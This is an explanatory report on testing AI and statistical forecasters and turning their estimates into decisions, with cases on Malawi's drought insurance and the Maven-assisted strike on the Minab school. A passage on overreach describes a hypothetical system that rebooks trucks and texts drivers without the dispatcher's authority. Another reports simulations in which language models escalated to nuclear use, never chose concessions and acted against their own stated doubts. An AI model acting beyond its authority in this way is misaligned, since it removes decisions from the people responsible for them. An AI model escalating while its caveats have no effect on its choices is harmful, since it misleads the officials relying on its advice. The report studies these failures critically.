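Live tests are slow, since a rainy season may bring only a few dozen flood warnings. Developers therefore often run a system on past events, which they call backtesting. Backtests of a language model can be badly misleading, because its training text may include the outcome. A model that gives a 95 percent chance that a certain dam would burst in 2023 may be repeating news reports of the burst. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this temporal knowledge leakage.

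Telling a language model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably sort their knowledge by date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to pretend not to know the answers.

Outcomes can also leak through web searches and through the choice of questions, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). In one example, a search limited to dates before 6 January 2021 returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened at the Capitol that day, so its place in the results was a clue. In another example, a company shuts down and few news articles mention it afterwards. People who draw test questions from later news will therefore rarely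 ask about the company, although a forecaster at the time might well have had to answer questions about it.

The agency would make a similar mistake if it picked test mornings from its drivers' incident reports. Drivers file these reports when there is trouble, so a system that always predicted trouble would do well. The agency should instead test the system on every morning with a flood warning, using the early rainfall estimates rather than the corrected ones.

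Leakage has undermined claims that AI matches the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of people. The result did not hold on a different set of questions, and the system did worse than the crowd without a statistical correction, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The developers of AIA Forecaster reported a score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They also used questions that had already been resolved, and they found leaks in 1.65 percent of their search results, which could matter when the gap is only 0.003.

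The agency's log is safer than most material for a backtest, because few web pages mention a small rural bridge. A flood that made international news would be riskier to use. The agency should also withhold the records for some mornings from the vendor, who might otherwise adjust the system until it fits them.

### New places, seasons and opponents

The results of even a fair test apply only to conditions like those of the test. Nemkova counted English-language news articles per violent event and found 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. In the seven least-covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in about a quarter of them. In the four most-covered, GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred. Neither model could distinguish a dangerous month from a calm one in those groups, and this can't be seen in an average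 over all 22 countries. The statistical formula, which had no information about the country, scored between 0.37 and 0.41 in every group.

Nemkova attributes this to uneven news coverage. That is plausible, but the groups also differ in how often violence escalated, and GPT-4o was right 115 times out of 120 by always answering "no". Whatever the cause, a forecast that never changes is no use to someone who needs a warning in one of these countries.

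A change of season can make a system's judgements as inaccurate as a change of country can. In the rainy season, the bridge is impassable on 10 percent of evenings. The agency's radar map shows water on 85 percent of those evenings and on 10 percent of the passable ones, so when it shows water, there is a 49 percent chance that the bridge is impassable. Suppose that in the dry season the bridge is impassable on only 1 percent of evenings, and that smooth, dry sand makes the map show water on 30 percent of the passable ones. The chance that the bridge is impassable when the map shows water is then about 3 percent, but a system that still uses the rainy-season figures will report 49 percent.

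Smugglers, unlike rivers, react to forecasts, so a system that did well on past records may stop working. Suppose a coastguard's system flags ships that switch off their transponders, and it has performed well on years of records. Once captains learn that switching off the transponder brings a patrol boat, they may leave it on and broadcast a false position. The system would then catch hardly anyone, though it would still score well on the old records. Staff can look for such weaknesses by playing the smuggler and trying to evade the system, but they will probably miss some tricks that real smugglers find.

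Systems based on language models also become less accurate as their training data ages. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest in which performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years. Access to recent articles reduced the loss but didn't remove it. Some of the fall may be due to leakage, if the models saw the answers to the older questions in training. Either way, an agency should repeat its test after each change of model, region or season, and report each group's score separately.

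### When nobody learns the outcome

If a convoy takes a detour because the system advised against crossing a bridge, nobody finds out whether it could have crossed. The log still records a success when the trucks arrive.

Suppose that over 200 mornings with flood warnings the system advises the direct road on 150 and the detour on 50. Convoys get stuck on 4 of the 150 mornings, and every convoy on the detour arrives. If the agency counts each arrival as a correct judgement, the system was right on 196 of the 200 mornings, or 98 percent. A system that advised the detour every morning would score 100 percent by this count. But if the bridge was passable on 34 of the 50 detour mornings, the system was right about the bridge on only 162 of the 200 mornings, or 81 percent. Each of the 34 unnecessary detours added about nine hours. A detour can be a wise precaution even when the bridge turns out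 to be passable, but the convoy's arrival isn't evidence that the forecast was correct.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is worst for high estimates, because those make people change their plans. The agency might collect hundreds of outcomes for mornings with a 5 percent estimate and none for mornings with a 90 percent estimate, so it would never learn whether the 90 percent estimates were accurate. If the developers then retrain the system on the log and treat every detour as a confirmed closure, the system will become more confident without any new evidence.

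For a coastguard, the missing outcomes are those of the ships the system didn't flag. Crews board the flagged ships and learn which flags were false alarms, but nobody boards the rest, so missed smugglers go undetected.

An agency can at least report what it doesn't know. The true figure in the example lies between 73 percent, if the bridge was passable on all 50 detour mornings, and 98 percent, if it was passable on none. Narrowing that range costs money or adds risk:

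- **Later inspection.** Someone visits the bridge or phones a resident. A call is cheap, but a resident may not know what a loaded truck can manage. A visit takes most of a day, and by the afternoon the river may have dropped.
- **Random verification.** The agency inspects the bridge at 08:00 on a random sample of detour mornings. The choice has to be random, because staff would otherwise pick the easy days. If it checks 10 of the 50 mornings and finds the bridge impassable on 3, the true share could still be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The agency could also send a random few convoys down the direct road against the system's advice, but that risks trucks and drivers. An empty pickup is safer, although a bridge that bears a pickup may not bear 20 tonnes.
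- **Running the system without acting on it.** For a season, the system records its estimates where the dispatcher can't see them, and the dispatcher decides as before. Its estimates then can't affect which outcomes go missing, but the dispatcher will still avoid the bridge on days that look bad, so someone has to inspect it on those days. The agency also gives up a season of possible benefit. If a truck is lost on a morning when the hidden estimate was 95 percent, it will have to explain why nobody passed on the warning.

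These remedies work for the bridge because its state doesn't depend on the convoy's route. Often, though, the action changes what the system predicted. If a system forecasts famine in a district and grain arrives in time, there is no famine, and no inspection can show whether there would have been one without the grain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a test about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The institute's researchers are now using a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which a relief agency can't do with a real district.

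### How accurate intelligence analysts are

Political forecasts largely avoid this problem when the outcome becomes public regardless of what the forecast's reader does. Even so, most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

From 2005 to 2011, a unit of 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. One example gives a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Mandel and Barnes had experts look up what happened for 1,514 such forecasts. The mean Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while always stating the base rate would have scored 0.240. In 94 percent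 of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to something that happened or below 50 percent to something that did not.

Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a 75 percent chance tended to happen more often than that. Replacing each stated probability with a more extreme one, such as 90 percent instead of 75, cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts, since it would make overconfident forecasts worse.

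The main score leaves out forecasts with unclear outcomes and those without numbers. Mandel and Barnes checked whether this made the analysts look more accurate than they were by adding each group back with middling values, and the score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097. A more serious limitation is that the analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their questions may have been easy. Countries seldom start wars in any given six months, so a rule that always predicts no change might also have scored well, but Mandel and Barnes didn't test one.

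### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term public questions by the second half of 2026. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI notes that the answers can't be in the training data because the test asks about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from data series, including records of political violence and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

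The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but these objections are reasonable.

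*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a more recent comparison from Metaculus, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to rule out chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an agency that buys an ordinary bot shouldn't expect it to perform as well as the best ones.

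AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A month earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) had compared such tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, which makes the caution more persuasive.

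These results can't be compared directly with the Canadian analysts' 0.074, because the questions differ. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models scored between 0.18 and 0.22 on 1,367 events. The prediction market scored about the same on those events, so the models probably scored much worse than the analysts only because the events were harder to predict.

It is less clear how much the systems work out for themselves. On many ForecastBench questions they can see the current market price, which already combines the views of many people. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the forecasters on ForecastBench with a simple rule that repeats the price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The allowance is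 needed because, with 527 tests at the usual 5 percent level, about 26 forecasters would appear to differ from the price by luck alone. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't reliably beat the price either.

This is somewhat encouraging for a relief agency, but mainly for questions that journalists and traders follow closely, such as whether a government will close a border next month. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench also lean towards the shortest time horizons. The convoy's question about the bridge has a short horizon too, but nobody trades on the answer and hardly anyone writes about the bridge. The agency will have to measure the system's accuracy there itself, by checking its answers against reports from the resident who can see the river.

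## Turning an estimate into a recommended action

Even if the agency has tested its system on enough mornings to trust an estimate of 73 percent, the dispatcher can't choose a road from that number alone. The choice also depends on how much worse it would be to strand the convoy at the river than to take the detour.

### The cost-loss rule

In the convoy example, the detour adds $20,000 to the agency's bill for fuel, truck hire and guards. A convoy stranded at the bridge would cost it $40,000 in recovery, repairs and ruined maize. The agency pays the $20,000 whatever state the bridge turns out to be in. On the direct road, it pays nothing extra if the bridge is passable and $40,000 if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that the bridge is impassable, the direct road costs *p* × $40,000 on average, and the detour is cheaper when

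*p* > 20,000 / 40,000 = 50 percent.

The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to study the value of forecasts, is to act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid.

The agency's estimate was 94 or 73 percent, depending on how many of its reports were independent, and 40 percent if the phone mast had failed. The direct road's average cost is then $37,600, $29,200 or $16,000, respectively. The convoy should take the detour in the first two cases and the direct road in the third. Whether the mast failed therefore matters much more to this decision than whether the flood map already used the rainfall forecast, because 94 and 73 percent both lead to the detour.

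An agency choosing between two forecasting systems should compare the decisions they lead to, as well as their average errors. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) compares physics-based and machine-learned weather models this way, using decisions in farming, civil protection and renewable energy.

The same arithmetic gives the value of checking the bridge. With a 73 percent chance that it is impassable, the dispatcher's best choice without more information is to pay $20,000 for the detour. If someone could find out for certain, the agency would pay for the detour only when it was needed, at an average cost of 0.73 × $20,000 = $14,600. It should be willing to spend up to $5,400 on the check, and sending a motorcyclist with a phone to look costs far less. At 50 percent, where the two roads are equally good, the check would be worth $10,000. A system that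 compares only the two roads will never suggest sending the motorcyclist, because its rule can't add options to the list.

If the agency takes the detour on 100 mornings with a well-calibrated 73 percent estimate, about 27 of the detours will be unnecessary. The policy still saves money, because the 100 detours cost $2 million and taking the direct road every time would cost about $2.9 million. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply the rule to the fable. The villagers lose some working time whenever they run up the hill, and lose the flock if they stay at home when the wolf comes. If the flock is valuable enough, they should keep running after several false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that perhaps the boy's mistake was "to overestimate the rationality of the villagers". Drivers may also stop heeding warnings after a few unnecessary detours, so a threshold that is correct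 by this calculation can be too low in practice.

### Value judgements in the threshold

So far the detour's cost includes only the agency's own spending, but the detour also delivers the food about nine hours later. If the agency values that harm at $15,000, the detour costs $35,000 in all and the threshold rises to 35,000 / 40,000 = 87.5 percent. (The $40,000 already includes the harm from food that arrives late because the convoy is stranded.) The estimate of 73 percent is now below the threshold, so the convoy should take the direct road.

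The agency might also consider the danger to its drivers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a driver drowns if a convoy is stranded, and the agency counts a death as a $2 million loss. That adds $20,000 to the expected loss from a stranded convoy, and the recommendation at 73 percent changes back.

| What the agency counts | Cost of detour | Loss if stranded | Threshold | At 40% | At 73% | At 94% |
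|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own money | $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% | Direct | Detour | Detour |
| Late food as well | $35,000 | $40,000 | 87.5% | Direct | Direct | Detour |
| Late food and the drivers' lives | $35,000 | $60,000 | 58% | Direct | Detour | Detour |

The evidence about the river is the same in every row. The $15,000 is 75 cents for each of the 20,000 people waiting for food. Somebody has to decide whether that is the right figure, because satellites can't measure it.

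People who face different losses will also want different thresholds. The haulier could lose trucks and families in the town could go hungry, so they could accept the same 73 percent and still disagree about which road to take. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses the cost-loss model to explore how the benefit of a forecast varies between users in this way. A dispatcher who sees only "take the detour" can't tell whose losses the advice took into account. If nobody gives a language model this information, it will usually recommend a road anyway, and it may be impossible to recover how it weighed the options.

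### Four forms of overreach

A system can go beyond its evidence by inferring purpose from appearance. Suppose satellite images show that twelve trucks have stood beside a grain warehouse for three days. The system reports that traders are hoarding and recommends a police raid. The images establish how many trucks there are and where, but the trucks may be waiting for a bridge to reopen. The same mistake is far more dangerous in a military system such as Maven, where the recommendation can be a strike.

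Uncertainty can also disappear between one step and the next. Suppose there is a 73 percent chance that the bridge is impassable. If it is, there is a 60 percent chance that the town will run out of maize by Friday, and otherwise a 10 percent chance. The chance of a shortage is then

0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.10 ≈ 0.47, or 47 percent.

A system that treats "bridge impassable" as a fact in its next step will report a 60 percent chance of a shortage by Friday. If it then treats the shortage as a fact too, it may recommend an airlift as though the shortage were certain. Each step looks reasonable because the system seems to choose the more likely answer, but the shortage was actually slightly less likely than not.

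Another form of overreach is to rank options by what is easy to measure. After a storm, software can count collapsed roofs in every district overnight, but not the people without clean water. If it ranks districts for relief by collapsed roofs, a district where families live in a camp under plastic sheeting may come last, so the ranking can be useless even when the count is accurate.

Finally, a system can act beyond its authority. The agency may have given its system access to the haulier's booking software to see which trucks are free. If the system rebooks the trucks for the upstream road and texts the drivers, it has made a decision that belongs to the dispatcher. This is overreach even if the detour is the better choice, because nobody responsible for the convoy has weighed the delay to the food against the risk to the trucks.

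### Language models that staff a wildfire

*Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on two recommendations that wildfire managers need every day: how many people to assign to a fire and how much to spend. The software groups satellite detections of burning ground into clusters and looks up the terrain, weather, population and nearest fire stations. It condenses these into a short text, adds the staffing and spending from similar days in other fires, and gives everything to a language model. The data came from 14 large Californian fires in 2020, with nine used as past cases and five for testing.

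Chen and colleagues compared ten language models with two conventional methods: a formula that estimates the workload from the fire's heat and size, and a neural network trained on recent days. On each of the five test fires, the best language model came closer to the recorded staffing than either conventional method. But the best model differed from fire to fire, and no model beat the formula on all five. A fire chief has to choose a model in advance, and on the CZU fire in Santa Cruz County, seven of the ten had a larger average error in staffing than the formula.

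The geographic data seems to help. For a fire in thinly populated country, GPT-5 recommended two to three times the actual staffing without the data, but came close to the actual figure when it had the data and took the low population into account. Chen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the benefit, so it isn't a typical result.

The test treated the staffing and spending in the incident commanders' daily reports as the correct answers, so a model scored well by recommending what the commanders did. This can show whether a model imitates experienced commanders, but not whether following the model's advice would lead to better results, such as saving more homes. Four of the five test fires started between 16 and 18 August 2020, so the commanders were probably competing for crews. The records may therefore show how many people were available rather than how many each fire needed.

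The instructions to the models also contain a value judgement. When a fire is under control but not yet stable, the developers tell the model to "maintain or increase resources until true stability is confirmed". That is sensible for a fire beside a town, but for a fire in empty forest it can keep crews from another town that needs them. A fire chief who reads a recommendation for 600 people sees reasons about fuel, terrain and crew fatigue, but may not know that the developers told the model to favour caution.

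### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also worried that language models would give aggressive military advice. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

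Payne wanted to study longer crises, in which each side can build or lose a reputation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident.

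The models used nuclear weapons often. The table gives the share of games in which each one reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

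These percentages are not a reliable forecast of what the models would advise in a real crisis. The game had winners and losers, and in some scenarios it ended on a known turn, so a losing side had little reason to hold back at the end, whereas real leaders have to live with what follows. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, and one side's description included a taste for risk. No people played the same game, so it is unclear whether they would have used fewer weapons. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas an adviser still has to persuade someone. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason.

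Some of the other results depend less on whether the game was realistic, so they are more useful to people who take advice from a language model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An official who adds "we must decide by noon" to a question might therefore get different advice about the same facts. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

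No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. A leader who saw only such a model's preferred action would never see a concession proposed. It would be safer to ask for every option with its likely consequences, and to be suspicious if the same kind of option is always ranked last.

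The models' written doubts also had little effect on what they did. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini wrote that an opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real attack, but still predicted only a threat, and the opponent attacked that turn. A caveat in a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the risk affected the recommendation. An analyst can test whether it did by removing the fact behind the caveat and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

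### The case for automatic triggers

Agreeing on a trigger before the emergency removes some of the worst causes of delay. A government doesn't have to wait for a damage survey or for donors to meet, and officials can't hold back the money to avoid the embarrassment of declaring a famine.

The cost-loss rule can set the threshold for acting. If paying families $1 million before a flood would avoid $4 million in losses, the payment is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 25 percent. If an agency pays when the chance is 30 percent, about seven in ten payments will not be followed by a flood, and the agency should explain this to its donors before the first payment.

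Recent payouts suggest that money arranged in advance can arrive quickly. After two cyclones hit Madagascar on 31 January and 10 February 2026, the response mobilised more than $29 million, according to NewsGhana's *Africa's Climate Finance Model Pays Out as Madagascar Cyclones Hit Hard*. About $5.6 million came from insurance with an automatic trigger and $3.8 million from parallel insurance for humanitarian partners. The largest part, $19.9 million, came from a reserve the government drew on.

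Malawi and Mozambique received $22.3 million from the same reserve programme after floods a few weeks earlier. Club of Mozambique's *Rapid flood response funding Malawi and Mozambique secure over USD 22.3 million* reports that the money arrived within seven business days. That period began when the governments requested the money, not when the floods began. Most of the recent evidence therefore supports having the money ready, which is different from letting a model decide when to release it. The figures come largely from the organisations that run the schemes, and they measure how fast governments got the money, not how much it improved people's diets.

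### Malawi's drought insurance in 2015–16

The best-known failure of a trigger involved African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency that insures governments against drought and other disasters. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a chosen crop got enough water. It then uses stored data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate how many people the drought has affected and what it would cost to help them. ARC pays the government if that cost exceeds the threshold in the policy.

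Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 season, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid. The policy would pay out if the drought affected more than 1.39 million people and the cost of helping them exceeded $58.58 million. A severe drought followed, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016.

| Estimate or threshold | People |
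|---|---|
| Affected, according to the model as first set up | 20,594 |
| Needed for a payout | 1.39 million |
| Affected, according to the model with the crop corrected | About 2 million |
| In need of food aid, according to the government and its partners in May 2016 | 6.5 million |

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that its satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges. The error came from the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many had switched to a variety that takes 90. Long-season maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later, but the faster variety had no time to recover, and that year's rain fell at particularly bad times for it. A Malawian official quoted in The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout* confirmed that changing only the crop assumption raised the estimate from about 20,000 to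 2 million.

The old assumption had stayed in the model partly because it fitted the past. Reeves cites an interim analysis in which ARC suggested that the mistake may have come from fitting the model to earlier droughts instead of to current farming. A model can pass a test on historical records and still rely on outdated information, such as the 2014 survey of the convoy's bridge.

The payout came far too late for its purpose. Malawi had planned to receive money in May 2016 and start distributing food by August, but ARC announced the $8.1 million payout in November, and the money arrived in January 2017. It covered about 2 percent of the $395 million that the government estimated it needed. If the model had estimated that 6.5 million people were affected, the policy would probably have paid its maximum of $30 million under the same terms.

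Basis risk is insurers' term for the gap between what a policy pays and what people lose. Malawi had already had this problem with an earlier scheme, which based payouts on a national average of drought conditions. The scheme never paid, because whenever one region was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold.

ARC and its critics disagree about how much the crop explains. ARC concluded that the model itself was sound and that, once corrected, it gave a reasonable picture of conditions on the ground. Reeves objects that the model also ignored rising food prices and the damage from the previous year's floods and drought. According to VOA, ARC rejected his report's findings. KfW, the German state bank through which Germany funds the scheme, presented the payout as a successful test. The crop was clearly the main reason for the first refusal. But even the corrected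 figure was less than a third of the number of people in need of food aid. Such a gap is to be expected, because the model measures the effect of rain on a crop, and hunger also depends on prices and savings.

Such estimates can change greatly with the model's settings. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView* (Bavandi, 2017), a World Bank review requested by ARC's management, changed the model's settings for Malawi one at a time. A single plausible change could move the estimated loss in a bad year by as much as $115 million, compared with an average loss of $78 million in such years. The length of the growing season was one of the three most important settings. When several settings changed together, the errors went in both directions, so multiplying the results by a standard correction could not have fixed the model.

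### Repairing a trigger

ARC corrected the crop setting, issued an amended policy and promised to check the data that governments supply more closely. Malawi asked ARC to train the officials who set up the model and to review its performance. Bavandi recommended warning each country about the three or four settings that matter most, and showing a range of possible losses instead of one figure. Officials could not tell from the single figure of 20,594 that another reasonable assumption would produce 2 million.

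It is hard to say how well the reforms have worked. Malawi didn't renew its policy for 2016–17, but was insured again by the 2023–24 drought, according to Africa Science News' *UNHCR provides critical assistance to Malawi nationals and refugees amid crippling drought*. ARC's total payouts have grown to more than $170 million according to KT Press' *Africa needs stronger agricultural financing to withstand climate shocks* (2026), or over $250 million according to NewsGhana. Neither total counts the droughts the model missed. ARC's director general told KT Press that basis risk remains a limitation and that governments should combine insurance with reserves, credit and social protection.

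A separate reserve can cover some of the cases a trigger misses. In November 2026 the African Development Bank launched a programme for Sudan that includes $2 million for local droughts that the national insurance might not cover, according to allAfrica's *Soudan*. This should help when a drought is too small to change a national figure much. Such a reserve would have done little for Malawi, where the drought affected most of the country and the needs were far larger.

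Malawi's greater need was a way to challenge the model. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. Evidence against the model's result was available early. ReliefWeb's *Severe drought in Southern Africa expected to drive large food assistance needs* reported that satellite images showed vegetation across large parts of the region at its lowest level in 15 years, and the Malawian government's own assessment was ready in May. Insurers have a reason to resist reviews, since a payout that can be negotiated is no longer automatic. The German government, one of ARC's main funders, said in November 2016 that it didn't want to set a precedent for this.

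The parties can agree in advance on the grounds for a review, as they do on the trigger. A policy might require a review whenever a field survey finds at least ten times as many people in need as the model estimates, and give an independent panel two weeks to decide. In Malawi the survey found more than 300 times as many, so under this rule the review would have begun in May, when the money could still have bought food before the lean season.

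## A case in full: the Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An outdated entry contributed to the deaths, as an outdated entry about maize had held up Malawi's insurance money. US military records still listed the school's site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's armed forces. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had planned its strikes with the help of the Maven Smart System.

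### What the system does

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to detect objects in drone video, and now covers every step from observation to the order to strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes it in detail. The software company Palantir builds the system, which shows satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

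Image-recognition models look for possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and the software draws a yellow box around each one. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for nearby forces that could hit it. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program. Distance, fuel and time help the user decide how to hit a target, but they don't show whether it was labelled correctly.

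Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English, analyse documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Interpreting intent goes much further than counting vehicles, because no sensor records intent. Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude when the war began. The Pentagon has since moved to replace it after a contract dispute over limits on its use.

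### The claims made for it

The best-known claim is that, with Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. It comes from an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, which CSIS quotes without naming its author. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, people once moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

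A simple calculation suggests that analysts now spend less time on analysis for the same output, although these claims imply that they have more time to think. If Cukor's 3 percent applied to the cell in Iraq, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 doing only analysis would do a third as much. The calculation is rough, because Cukor's figure was a remark in an interview and wasn't about that cell. It does show that a commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

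Most of these claims concern speed and come from people who built or ran the system. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no figures on how often the targets turned out to be what Maven's users believed they were.

### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the IRGC base were part of the same compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall between them to 2015 and reports that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. Images from December 2025, two months before the strike, show dozens of people playing in the yard, according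 to a CNN investigation summarised in LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026).

At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the same building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

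That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office reported "long-standing deficiencies" in it. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Each target has an agency responsible for updating its record. For the school, this was probably either Centcom's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post.

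CNN reported in July that alerts in the targeting databases marked some Iranian records as years old and in need of rechecking. LiFO reported that a senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the one that turned out to be a school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

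*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites largely unchecked. Checking mobile sites first makes sense for keeping locations current, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct. The missiles hit the intended place, which had been a school for years.

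### The first day of the war

The most detailed account of the planning is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this left less time to finalise targets.

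Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. The school site still had its old classification when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to assess how proposed targets fit an operation's aims, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

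Two checks might still have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had built up civilian-harm teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Officials had decided not to involve the team in planning, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Its reviews had become routine in recent years but weren't mandatory.

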